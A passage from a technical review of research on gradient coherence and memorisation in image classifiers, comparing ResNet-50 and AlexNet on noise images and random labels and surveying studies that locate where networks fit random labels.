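Within each network, m-coherence is still higher on real data than on random data, by a factor of about eight or more in ResNet-50 and a little over two in AlexNet. But an m-coherence of 40 accompanied generalisation in ResNet-50 and pure memorisation in AlexNet, so the value alone can't show which of two architectures will generalise better.

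This is a reason to be cautious about using gradient agreement to choose between architectures, which *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* mentions as a use of the gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR). Comparing networks of the same design may be safer. Liu and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, varying the number of channels from 6 to 20, the training set from 1,000 to 15,000 images and the share of randomised labels from none to half. They used the gradients to predict how much of each step's improvement would carry over to test images. Early in training, the predictions fitted the measured values well across all these settings, and the two still correlated strongly after 2,500 epochs.

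AlexNet's result on noise also shows why the one-step calculation can't be applied late in training. At an m-coherence of 40, the calculation would imply that nearly all of a step's improvement carries over to unseen noise images, even though no network can learn to label them.

Chatterjee and Zielinski suggest that the timing of the late peak may matter, because their bound on the generalisation gap gives more weight to coherence early in training. But an m-coherence of 40 barely changes the bound, regardless of when it occurs.

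Chatterjee and Zielinski's main response is that the AlexNet result shows a limitation of the measure and does not contradict the theory. They base this on the coherence of individual layers. In AlexNet's first convolutional layer, m-coherence was approximately 1 on noise and much higher on photographs. The dense layers had far higher values, which were similar for both kinds of data, and Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute the network's high overall m-coherence to these layers.

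They found the same contrast in the first layer when they measured coherence over all 1.28 million training images. This is a stricter check because small departures from the orthogonal limit grow with sample size. For example, a value of 1.1 in a sample of 50,000 would become about 3.6 in the full set.

The layer-wise pattern is clear, but Chatterjee and Zielinski examined individual layers after coherence over the whole network had failed to separate real from random data cleanly. A stronger test would predict in advance which layers of another network should have low coherence on random data.

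### Random labels

Noise images lack the edges and textures of photographs, so low coherence on noise might come from the images themselves. Random labels avoid this problem because the photographs stay the same.

Chatterjee and Zielinski ran several experiments of this kind, again with plain SGD, fixed learning rates and no regularisation:

- ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with coherence measured on 50,000 images.
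- AlexNet without dropout on ImageNet, also with 50,000 images.
- AlexNet without dropout on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images. This network trained for 300 epochs at a learning rate of 0.005, on pictures enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels square.
- A dense network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units on MNIST, with 10,000 images and a learning rate of 0.1.

They report that real and random data generally differed in these experiments much as they had in ResNet-50 on noise. But they plot the results as curves without stating peak values, so the 40 and the 5 can't be compared with figures for random labels. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST curves are also on a different scale because their samples are smaller. The same level of coherence that gives an m-coherence of 40 among 50,000 images gives only about 9 among 10,000.

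As a check on the ResNet-50 result, every mini-batch gradient was rescaled to length 1 in both training and measurement, because batches with unusually long gradients can dominate coherence. M-coherence was still much higher with true labels than with random ones.

The layer-by-layer measurements cover only noise images. Gradients in AlexNet's first layer are orthogonal on noise, but they may not be on photographs with random labels, because those photographs still have edges in common.

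In another experiment, Chatterjee and Zielinski gave random labels to half of the ImageNet training images and trained ResNet-50 on the mixture. Coherence was higher among the correctly labelled images, which the network also learned much faster. Both groups contained the same kind of photograph and were used in the same training run, so neither the learning rate nor the architecture can explain the difference.

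### Easy and hard photographs

Coherence also differs between groups of real, correctly labelled photographs. To find out which images ResNet-50 learns early, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained it to 50% training accuracy eight times from different starting weights. In all eight runs, it classified the same 252,186 images correctly and the same 248,551 incorrectly. They then built an "easy" dataset from images it misclassified in at most three runs and a "hard" one from images it misclassified in at least five, each with 500,000 training images and 50,000 test images.

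A ResNet-50 trained on the easy dataset had significantly higher coherence and a smaller generalisation gap than one trained on the hard dataset. Coherence was also higher for the easiest images than for the hardest during ordinary ImageNet training. This measurement is less reliable in ResNet-50, because each group of images has its own batch statistics. The same images were easy for AlexNet, and their gradients again agreed more than those of the hardest images, but by less than in ResNet-50.

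Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet on one image at a time to test whether easy images are easier to fit whatever else is in the training set. The network needed 43.12 steps on average for an easy image and 40.76 for a hard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that an image's difficulty arises only from its relation to the rest of the training set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network can fit a single image by giving the same answer to every input, so it may never have to use what makes a photograph easy or hard to recognise.

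### How coherence changes during training

In the first few steps, m-coherence can be very high. When AlexNet trained on ImageNet, each example in the sample of 50,000 helped thousands of others, even when all the images were noise. This happened while the loss was above 6.9, the value for a network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability. The starting weights were so poor that almost any example pushed the network towards more moderate predictions. The test loss fell along with the training loss, so this early agreement does generalise, although the network had not learned to tell the classes apart. Chatterjee and Zielinski leave these steps out of their other plots, and the peaks given above exclude them.

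After that, coherence rises to a peak and then falls back to about the orthogonal limit. Chatterjee and Zielinski saw this rise and fall, with many small fluctuations, across several architectures and datasets. One exception was a dense network on MNIST, where coherence starts high because the pattern in the data is so easy to find. Since the rise and fall also occur on random data, they regard it as an effect of optimisation rather than a sign of generalisation.

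The fall is easier to explain. Coherence over the whole sample drops as the gradients of fitted examples shrink towards zero. It also drops if these gradients instead become orthogonal to those of the examples still to be fitted, which Chatterjee and Zielinski assume can happen. Suppose a fraction r of a sample of m examples remains unfitted, with coherence α_u among them, and the leftover gradients of the fitted examples are orthogonal to each other as well. Then

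mα ≤ r · mα_u + 1.

If 5,000 of 50,000 images are still unfitted, and their gradients agree as much as those of the whole sample did when m-coherence peaked at 40, then m-coherence over the whole sample can't exceed 0.1 × 40 + 1 = 5.

Chatterjee and Zielinski find the rise harder to explain and offer two possible mechanisms. One is that parameters on which the examples agree account for a growing share of the total gradient. This happens when a two-layer model is trained on their "real" toy dataset. The shared feature grows so much faster than the private ones that m-coherence rises from 2.5 to nearly 4, the maximum for four examples.

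The other is that agreement on a single parameter can rise. They illustrate this by fitting y = wx to the points (2, 3) and (1, 9). With half the squared error as the loss, the two gradients are

g₁ = 4w − 6 and g₂ = w − 9.

If training starts at w = −11, the two gradients are −50 and −20, and coherence is about 0.84. At w = −1 both are −10, so coherence is 1. Training ends at w = 3, where the gradients are 6 and −6 and coherence is 0. The initial rise happens only because the gradients, which already point the same way, become more equal in length. Coherence can therefore rise without a network having learned a common pattern.

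### The higher values reported in 2020

An earlier preprint by the same researchers, *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All* (2020), reported that m-coherence reached the hundreds in ResNet and Inception networks on ImageNet with completely random labels. This was much more surprising, because the value should be close to 1 if the networks fitted each example separately. The researchers interpreted this to mean that over-parameterised networks find common patterns even where generalisation is impossible. Carbonnelle quotes the conclusion that the connection between gradient alignment and generalisation "is complicated".

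The preprint's measurements used the stored averages of batch normalisation. Chatterjee and Zielinski later dropped this method, partly because lagging averages inflated coherence. This probably happens because outdated averages distort the activations of all images in a similar way, so every gradient includes a correction for the same error. The inflation would be greatest when a network starts to fit its random labels and the loss drops quickly.

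The 2022 paper does not compare the old and new methods on the same ResNet, so it isn't clear how much of the earlier result was due to this fault. But the fault can't fully explain high coherence on random data, because AlexNet has no batch normalisation and its m-coherence still reached 40 on noise.

### A signal-to-noise ratio that rose only on real labels

The results of Liu and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Chatterjee and Zielinski, who point out the disagreement. Liu and colleagues found that, in both a simple network and ResNet-18, average GSNR rose only with true labels, although the training loss went to zero with random labels too. They took this to mean that random labels offer no meaningful patterns. Chatterjee and Zielinski saw coherence rise on random data as well, slightly in ResNet-50 and by a large amount in AlexNet.

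Liu and colleagues attribute the rise on true labels to feature learning. They trained a network with 20 hidden units on 200 examples of y = x₀x₁ plus a little noise, and measured GSNR in its second layer. When they froze the first layer, which prevented the network from learning new features, GSNR fell at the start and stayed low. When they trained both layers, GSNR rose markedly, and the five hidden units they list all became more strongly correlated with the target.

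They also describe a feedback between layers. For a weight W in a later layer, a small step in one parameter of the earlier layers changes the average gradient of W by an amount that includes the term

−(η/n²) · W · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)²,

where η is the learning rate, n the number of examples and cᵢ the contribution of example i. If W is positive, the term makes its gradient more negative. Gradient descent then increases W, which makes the next change larger. The average gradient can grow in this way from step to step.

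The squared sum gives a reason to expect this effect to be weaker on random labels. If the contributions agree, the square grows like n² and cancels the n² in the denominator. If they are independent with an average of zero, it grows only like n, so the whole term shrinks as 1/n. But the derivation ignores other terms, and Chatterjee and Zielinski note that it accounts only for growth in the numerator of GSNR. The ratio could still fall if the variance grew faster.

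The disagreement may be partly due to scale. If gradient entries followed a Gaussian distribution, the 56% agreement in sign that Liu and colleagues measured with true labels would mean a GSNR of roughly 0.023, equivalent to an m-coherence of about 1,100 in a sample of 50,000. AlexNet's peak on noise corresponds to a value about 28 times lower, and ResNet-50's values on noise are more than 200 times lower. A rise that small could easily look flat beside the curve for true labels. High values are also more likely on CIFAR-10, where each class contains a tenth of the images, than on ImageNet, where each class contains only a thousandth.

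The results may also differ because the two measures average over parameters differently. If memorisation produces agreement in only a few parameters with large gradients, coherence will rise much more than average GSNR. Measuring both in one network on the same random labels would show whether the results conflict.

### What else differs between the two networks

ResNet-50 and AlexNet differ in many ways, so the gap between their values on noise has no single obvious cause. Batch normalisation may directly lower coherence in ResNet-50. It subtracts the batch mean, so shifting a unit's input by the same amount for every image doesn't change the output. In the layers before each normalisation, ResNet-50's gradients therefore can't share a component that produces such a shift, whereas AlexNet's can. In addition, the ResNet-50 figures come from mini-batch gradients, with no direct measurement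 to check them against.

Liu and colleagues also had trouble with batch normalisation, which they needed to train a deeper network on CIFAR-10. Their prediction of how much improvement would carry over to test images was no longer exact, even at the start of training. They suspected that the stored means and variances caused this, because these change during training but are not among the parameters whose gradients they measured.

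The learning rate was fifty times higher for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet, and it affects which weights a network passes through during training. Chatterjee and Zielinski chose the settings so that each network would fit random data in a reasonable time. Depth could also contribute, since Sankararaman and colleagues found more conflict between gradients in deeper networks. Training AlexNet with batch normalisation, or both networks at several learning rates, would help separate these effects.

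These differences do not affect comparisons within one network, because the architecture and training procedure are the same for photographs and noise. Chatterjee and Zielinski published two more runs of the main experiment for each network, making three in total. Three runs make a chance result unlikely when the difference is as large as ResNet-50's, but they are too few to show how closely further runs would match AlexNet's peak of 40, or whether its real-data peak would always be more than twice as high.

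## How a network can memorise while most of its gradients agree

AlexNet's m-coherence reached 40 on noise images even though the m-coherence of its first convolutional layer was near the orthogonal limit. This can happen in any network with more than one layer, as a short calculation shows.

### Whole-network coherence as a weighted average

A per-example gradient is a list of numbers that splits into one part for each layer. Its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts, and the same is true of the average gradient. For layer l, let αₗ be the layer-wise coherence and Gₗ the average squared length of the per-example gradients. By the definition of coherence, the average gradient in that layer has squared length αₗGₗ. With K layers, the coherence of the whole network is therefore

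α = (α₁G₁ + … + α_K·G_K) / (G₁ + … + G_K) = f₁α₁ + … + f_K·α_K,

where fₗ is layer l's share of the total squared gradient length. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove this for any division of the gradient into separate parts, down to single parameters. Multiplying by m gives the same rule for m-coherence.

Take an invented network in which one layer has an m-coherence of 1 and 20% of the squared gradient length, and the other layers have an m-coherence of 50 and the remaining 80%. The whole network then has

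mα = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 50 = 40.2.

The layer in which examples have nothing in common lowers the total only from 50 to 40. A value of 50 also doesn't require much agreement. In a sample of 50,000 images from 1,000 classes, a layer would reach it if each image's gradient matched those of its own class and was orthogonal to all others.

The formula does not include the number of parameters in a layer. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) reports the size of the gradient in each layer of an AlexNet with batch normalisation after one training step. Squaring and adding these figures gives the convolutional layers about 36% of the total, although such layers hold only about 5% of the parameters. The first layer accounts for 15% of the total. These figures are only a rough guide to fₗ because they come from batch gradients, which understate the share of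 layers where examples disagree.

The shares can also change while the network computes the same function. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, dividing one layer's weights and biases by 2.6 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 2.6 leaves the output the same. But the first layer's gradients grow by a factor of 2.6, and the gradients for the next layer's weights shrink by the same factor. If the invented network had just two layers, with the incoherent one first, this would raise the incoherent layer's share from 20% to 92% and lower the whole-network m-coherence from 40 to about 5. Chatterjee and Zielinski criticise explanations based on flat minima because rescaling can change flatness in the same way. Rescaling also changes their whole-network measure, though it doesn't change layer-wise coherence.

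### Two neurons on the "random" dataset

Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate the problem with a linear network that has two hidden neurons. It takes the six inputs of their toy datasets and computes

h₁ = u₁x₁ + … + u₅x₅,
h₂ = v₁x₁ + … + v₆x₆,
output = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂.

Only h₂ has a connection to the sixth input, the feature that all examples share in the "real" dataset. Every weight starts at 0.01. If r is the target minus the output, the gradients of half the squared error are

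−r·w₁·xⱼ for uⱼ, and −r·w₂·xⱼ for vⱼ,
−r·h₁ for w₁, and −r·h₂ for w₂.

In the "random" dataset, each training example has a single nonzero input, which equals the example's target and is in a different position for each example. By symmetry, u₁ to u₄ share a common value u throughout training, v₁ to v₄ share a common value v, and all four errors have the same size e.

| Example | First-layer gradient (other entries zero) | Second-layer gradient |
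|---|---|---|
| 1 | −ew₁ for u₁, −ew₂ for v₁ | −e(u, v) |
| 2 | −ew₁ for u₂, −ew₂ for v₂ | −e(u, v) |
| 3 | −ew₁ for u₃, −ew₂ for v₃ | −e(u, v) |
| 4 | −ew₁ for u₄, −ew₂ for v₄ | −e(u, v) |

The first layer fits each example with its own weights, so its gradients are orthogonal and its m-coherence is 1. In the second layer the four gradients are identical and m-coherence is 4. At the start each layer contributes half of the squared gradient length, so m-coherence for the whole network is 2.5, as high as for the "real" dataset in the simple linear model. With small steps, the first layer's share rises to about 80% during training, and the whole-network value falls to 1.6. It never comes near 1, although the network learns almost nothing useful and the loss on the held-out example only falls from 0.50 to 0.48.

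The second layer's gradients agree because the gradient for w₁ depends on the first layer only through the value of h₁, which equals u times the target on the training examples. Four private weights produced those values here, but one weight on a shared feature could have produced the same values and so the same gradient for w₁. The two cases differ only on unseen examples. On the held-out example, h₁ is still only 0.01 in size, whereas a shared feature would have made it large.

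The same is true of any dense layer. Let h be the layer's inputs for an example and δ the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weight from input b to output a is δₐh_b, so the dot product of two examples' gradients is

(δᵢ · δⱼ)(hᵢ · hⱼ).

Two examples' gradients agree in that layer if the examples have similar inputs to it and similar errors, regardless of how the layers below produced those inputs. After a ReLU no input is negative, so hᵢ · hⱼ can't be negative either, which makes agreement more likely.

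In the first layer, h is the image. Noise images with a mean of zero are nearly orthogonal, so their gradients in this layer will tend to be nearly orthogonal too, regardless of the rest of the network. Much the same applies to convolutional filters. Chatterjee and Zielinski take the m-coherence of 1 in AlexNet's first layer as a sign that this layer is important for memorising noise, but they add that the result is unsurprising when the pixels are random. The low value would probably appear even if later layers did all the memorising.

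The gradients in that layer also can't all be orthogonal. AlexNet's first layer, as published, has 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, or about 35,000 in total, so at most that many nonzero gradients can be orthogonal to each other. With 50,000 images, an m-coherence of 1 must mean that positive and negative dot products roughly cancel.

Memorisation can also make gradients disagree in the later layers. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) counts a training example as memorised if it activates a hidden neuron that no other example activates. In the paper's two-layer ReLU network, these memorised examples share no active neurons, so their gradients are orthogonal in both layers. The whole-network figure would then reveal the memorisation. It fails to do so in the two-neuron example because the private weights all feed the same neurons.

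Switching to stiffness or the raw dot product would not help, because the gradients in the later layers really are similar. Chatterjee and Zielinski suggest looking for "minimum coherence cuts" instead. They don't define the term, but presumably a cut is a set of connections that separates the input from the output, and the least coherent one would limit how well the network can generalise. In the two-neuron network, the first layer is such a cut.

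### Feedback between layers

If the data do contain a shared feature, having several layers can help gradient descent to find it. In the two-layer linear model, each weight is a product uⱼwⱼ, and the gradients are

−r·xⱼ·wⱼ for uⱼ, and −r·xⱼ·uⱼ for wⱼ.

On the "real" dataset, the ratio of the shared gradient to a private one is therefore 4w₆/w₁. It starts at 4, its constant value in the one-layer model, and increases as w₆ grows faster than w₁, until the errors approach zero. By then the loss on the held-out example is below one millionth, compared with 0.02 for the one-layer model.

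Throughout this run, coherence stays at 1/4 for each private parameter and at 1 for each shared one. Whole-network m-coherence rises from 2.5 to nearly 4 only because the shared parameters account for a growing part of the squared gradient length, from 50% to about 99.9%.

The advantage depends on small starting weights. If all the weights start at 0.1 instead of 0.01, the shared product ends up about 31 times as large as each private one, rather than a thousand times. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses this dependence in simple deep linear networks. A network with large starting weights behaves like a linear model with fixed features (the kernel regime), while one with small starting weights enters a "rich" regime, where training can favour a few features.

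*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reports that, in regression with models of this type, very large starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and very small ones lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. For the "real" dataset, the first solution is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8), which the one-layer model finds, and the second is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which uses only the shared feature.

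Starting the two layers with weights of different sizes also pushes a network towards the kernel regime. By the formula in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021), if one layer's initial weights are 19 times as large as the other's and their product is unchanged, the effect is the same as making the product about 9.5 times as large.

### Starting weights that favour memorisation

The two-neuron network shows how unfavourable starting weights can stop the feedback from working. On the "real" dataset, h₁ has no access to the shared feature, so it can only memorise. With equal starting weights, w₂ soon outgrows w₁. Chatterjee and Zielinski then gave the memorising neuron a larger starting weight, setting w₁ to 0.1 or 0.2 and leaving w₂ at 0.01. w₂ still overtook w₁, but it no longer could when w₁ started large enough. These results come from solving the training equations for small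 steps.

| Starting w₁ | Final w₁ | Final w₂ | Held-out loss | Whole-network m-coherence near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 1.4 |

While the errors are large, the path through h₂ grows at more than twice the exponential rate of the path through h₁, but training ends once the network fits the examples. When w₁ starts at 1, the memorising path through h₁ fits them before the path through h₂ can catch up. The separate coherences of w₁ and w₂ are 1 in all three runs, so they can't be used to detect the failure. The coherence of the whole network does fall here, because most of the gradient is in the first layer's private weights.

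Full-sized networks behave similarly. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained networks on random labels and then continued training on the true ones. For the first stage, they made several copies of each image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave every copy its own random label. With plain SGD, ResNet-18 then fitted all the true CIFAR-10 labels but reached only 56.0% test accuracy, compared with 84.8% from an ordinary random start. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

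The networks' weights changed little in the second stage. When ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-10, its weights moved a distance of about 0.19 relative to their final size, compared with 0.89 from a random start. We would expect this if features left over from memorising made the true labels quick to fit. However, the researchers did not measure gradient agreement, so the link to the two-neuron example is an analogy.

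The damage was also reversible. In ResNet-18, adding weight decay in the second stage raised test accuracy to 83.2%, and adding data augmentation as well raised it to 94.2%, almost the same as training from a random start. Weight decay would also help in the two-neuron network, because it shrinks the oversized w₁ and gives w₂ time to grow.

### Is ResNet-50 harder to overfit?

On noise, ResNet-50's m-coherence usually stayed below 5, far lower than AlexNet's peak. Chatterjee and Zielinski end by asking whether this means overfitting is harder in ResNet-50, because it can't be as "local" (confined to a few layers). That inference holds only if the low m-coherence is a sign that ResNet-50 spreads its memorisation over many layers, and if spreading it out makes memorising harder.

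The weighted average gives some support to the idea that memorisation is spread out. If the total is below 5, layers with an m-coherence of 50 or more can hold at most a tenth of the squared gradient length, so most of it must lie where the gradients of noise images agree little. But that part could all lie in one layer. In the invented network, the total falls to 4.9 if the incoherent layer holds 92% of the squared gradient length instead of 20%, and the memorisation is as local as before.

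Some evidence suggests that gradient lengths vary across layers differently in different networks. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* reports that when ResNet-18 was trained on Tiny ImageNet with partly permuted labels, the gradient was much larger in the first layer than in later ones. The networks trained on CIFAR-100, including AlexNet, did not show this to the same extent. These figures describe total gradients rather than per-example ones, but a similar imbalance in ResNet-50 could by itself lower its whole-network coherence. Chatterjee and Zielinski give layer-wise values only for AlexNet, so this can't be checked.

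Batch normalisation may also help explain why ResNet-50 has a lower m-coherence than AlexNet on noise. In *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021) proved that in networks with random weights, repeated batch normalisation makes the hidden values of different examples increasingly orthogonal with depth. By the product formula above, orthogonal hidden values give orthogonal gradients, whether or not the network is memorising. This effect alone can't determine how well gradients agree after training begins, since ResNet-50 reached an m-coherence of about 40 on photographs.

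Depth may matter too, although ResNet-50's skip connections should limit its effect. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that gradients in plain networks look more like white noise as depth increases, and that this happens much less in residual networks.

Even if gradients disagree in every layer, this does not show that memorisation is spread across the layers. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) compared the average gradients of correctly and wrongly labelled images in ResNet-9, a small residual network. The cosine between the two averages was below −0.75 in all layers for most of the time the network was fitting the wrong labels. But near a minimum of the loss, the two groups' gradients have to cancel in every layer, regardless of where the network stores the wrong labels.

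Whether spread-out memorisation is harder depends on what "harder" means. If it means taking more training steps, the coherence of the whole network, α, matters wherever the memorisation happens. For a given learning rate and gradient length, the loss falls in proportion to α, so a network with an eighth of the coherence takes about eight times as many steps to make the same small improvement. A higher learning rate can make up for this, and ResNet-50's was fifty times AlexNet's.

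Orthogonal gradients can make fitting easier. Sankararaman and colleagues found that the cosines between gradients cluster more tightly around zero in wider networks, and that these networks train faster. On their account, opposing gradients slow training. An m-coherence near 1 can mean either that the gradients are orthogonal or that some agree and others oppose each other.

*Déjà Vu* (2018) provides the closest direct evidence on difficulty. Researchers trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 explicitly to remember sets of up to 100,000 photographs. VGG-16, which like AlexNet ends in large dense layers, generally converged faster than the residual networks. That fits the conjecture, but VGG-16 also has about 140 million parameters, twelve times as many as ResNet-18, and this alone may explain its faster convergence.

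## Where in a network random labels are fitted

Gradient agreement does not reliably show where a network fits random labels, so several research groups have examined trained networks directly. Most of them used small photographs with random or partly random labels, not the noise images on which AlexNet and ResNet-50 differed most.

### Ways of locating memorisation

| Method | Procedure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
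|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Classify images from the output of one layer, for example by the labels of the most similar training images | The depth at which images with the same assigned label have come together | Which weights brought them together |
| Rewinding | Give one layer the weights it had earlier in training and keep the rest | Whether the network needs that layer's later changes | Whether the layer stores labels or merely has to match its neighbours |
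| Removing neurons | Set units to zero until the prediction for an image changes | Which units the prediction depends on | Whether those units store the label or the prediction was fragile anyway |
| Random-label heads | Train an extra output to predict random labels from one layer's features | Whether the features distinguish individual training images | Whether the network itself uses that information |

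Probing and rewinding can point to different layers of the same network. Suppose one layer spreads the training images apart and the next attaches a random label to each. Probing would find the labels only after the second layer. But rewinding either layer would ruin the fit, because the second layer's weights only work with the first layer's trained output.

### What early layers learn from random labels

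Early layers can learn something useful about photographs even when every label is random. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and then on 25,000 other images. The second stage went faster than training from new random weights, whether the new labels were real or random. Weights tend to grow during training, which can itself change training speed, so the researchers scaled them back to their original overall size before the second stage. The speed-up remained, and it also appeared in ResNet-18 and on ImageNet. With real labels, however, the final test accuracy in the VGG16 example was lower than without the first stage.

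Their explanation concerns the covariance matrix of small image patches, Σₓ, which describes how pixel values vary together. Its eigenvectors are the patterns along which patches vary, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one pattern. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so patches vary most along smooth patterns.

Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels gives the first layer's weights a covariance matrix with the same eigenvectors as Σₓ, the covariance matrix of the inputs. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with mean zero and starting weights with no preferred direction. Reflecting all the inputs along one eigenvector of Σₓ changes neither their distribution nor that of the starting weights, and the random labels don't depend on the inputs. The same reflection must therefore leave the distribution of the trained weights unchanged, which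 is possible only if that eigenvector is also an eigenvector of the weights' covariance matrix.

The theorem describes an average over many training runs, but it holds for any learning rate and any number of classes. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the filters also stayed closely aligned with the image patches throughout training, with both real and random labels.

To test whether this alignment causes the speed-up, the researchers sampled new filters for a network with one convolutional layer from a Gaussian distribution with the learned covariance. These filters gave almost the same speed-up as the ones trained on random labels. Since the new filters could not contain the labels of particular images, the benefit came mainly from the statistics of the patches.

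They then calculated starting weights from the images alone, without training on random labels. In a network with three convolutional layers, test accuracy after 100 steps was 40% with these weights in all three layers and 31% with ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56% and 53%.

Training on random labels first can also slow the second stage, as it did for VGG16 with a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes. Many units, mostly in later layers, stopped responding to new images soon after the switch, which left less of the network available for learning. In a smaller network, widening the dense layer reduced the problem. Maennel and colleagues report that slowdowns were rare in their experiments.

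### Later layers in plain and residual networks

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* provides the strongest evidence that memorisation occurs in later layers. The researchers trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with half the labels permuted, then measured each layer's manifold capacity. This is the largest number of classes per feature at which a linear boundary can usually separate a random half of the classes from the rest. With 50 images per class, the lower bound is 2/50 = 0.04, the value for images that have nothing in common. They measured capacity for the mislabelled images twice, grouping them first by assigned label and then by true class.

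At the epoch with the highest test accuracy, the true classes of the mislabelled images became easier to separate from layer to layer. When the same images were grouped by assigned label, their separability stayed near the lower bound in every layer. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed, but in the last layers the assigned labels had become separable and the true classes had become harder to separate.

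| Network | Where assigned labels became separable | Effect of rewinding a single layer |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | From the second-last convolutional layer onwards | Rewinding the last convolutional layer restored over 90% of the best test accuracy |
| ResNet-18 | Last two layers measured | Rewinding either of the last two layers had an effect |
| AlexNet | Last three layers measured, but weakly | Rewinding the last layer recovered much of the lost test accuracy |

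VGG-16 recovered while its three dense layers, the ones nearest the output, kept their final weights. In ResNet-18, the best choice for the final layer was its random starting weights. This may be because a skip connection carries features past the reset layer.

Chatterjee and Zielinski attributed AlexNet's high m-coherence on noise to its dense layers, but this comparison can't show whether the original's two large hidden dense layers memorise. The AlexNet used here lacked them, and had five convolutional layers and only one dense layer.

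The same study also analysed why networks fit the permuted labels late in training. In the last layer, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is, for the weight from feature b to class a,

−average over images of [1 if the label is a, otherwise 0] × (feature b − its mean).

If labels are random, label a is independent of feature b, so the gradient terms from different images mostly cancel. The terms from correctly labelled images add up instead, as in the coherent-gradients argument.

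Measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 agreed with this analysis. But in AlexNet's last two layers, the permuted images had a substantial label-dependent gradient even early in training. The analysis explains the delay in fitting wrong labels, but not why the change with depth is so abrupt, which the researchers leave open. Vanishing gradients can't be the reason, since they did not occur in the early layers.

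Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured where in the network each image's prediction forms. At each layer, their probe finds the 30 training images with the most similar features and takes their most common label. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this label matches the network's final prediction and continues to match at every later layer.

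In a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised, probes on the earlier layers tended to assign mislabelled training images to their original classes, and only probes on the later layers switched to the random labels. During training, the network's own predictions for these images also tended to match the original classes first and the random labels later.

A probe that labels an image by a vote among its nearest neighbours is likely to locate memorisation in late layers. If a mislabelled cat's 30 nearest neighbours are cats, most of them correctly labelled, the vote gives "cat", even if the layer has already encoded some detail that identifies the picture. The probe detects the random label only once images with that label cluster in the layer's representation.

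Prediction depths agreed more closely between VGG16 and ResNet-18 than between VGG16 and a perceptron with seven hidden layers. Skip connections therefore seem to have less effect than convolution on which images a network resolves in its later layers. Prediction depth also depends on the training method. When Baldock and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, a very small learning rate and a loss that doesn't reward confidence, even the training images formed clear groups only in the last layers.

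### Training on altered copies of each image

A different training method makes the division between layers much sharper. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* describes networks with a convolutional encoder followed by a small dense network, the projector. When the researchers trained such a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels in the usual way, the accuracy of probing with the true labels fell from its level before training, from 36.9% to 34.3% at the earliest point measured and from 40.2% to 12.4% at the end of the encoder.

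They then used data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and recolours each image every time it appears, and sometimes blends it with another image. Every image kept its random label. The networks still fitted all the labels, but their encoders learned features useful for predicting the true classes. The table gives probe accuracy at the end of the encoder.

| Dataset | Network | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels, augmented | True labels, augmented |
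|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 44.3% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG11 | 18.9% | 6.0% | 46.4% | 59.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG11 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 29.4% | 43.8% |

In the augmented ResNet-18, probes predicted the random labels better than chance only from the projector onward. ResNet-18's encoder was better than VGG11's on two datasets and worse on the third, so the residual design had no consistent advantage.

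The researchers suggest that augmentation produces more versions than the network can fit separately, so it has to give all versions of an image similar features before attaching a label. To test whether different images of the same true class would have the same effect, they replaced the altered copies of each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 50 different images from its true class. With random labels, probe accuracy was then only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation, so the versions apparently have to come from the same image.

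This shows that a network can fit random labels almost entirely in its last layers, but networks may not do so in ordinary random-label experiments, which leave augmentation out. Maennel and colleagues excluded augmentation because it gives the network information about which differences between pictures to ignore.

### A few neurons in many layers

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* challenges the view that memorisation happens in the last layers. The researchers gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, and trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer for 50 epochs. In every layer, the wrongly labelled images produced about as large a total gradient as the other 90%.

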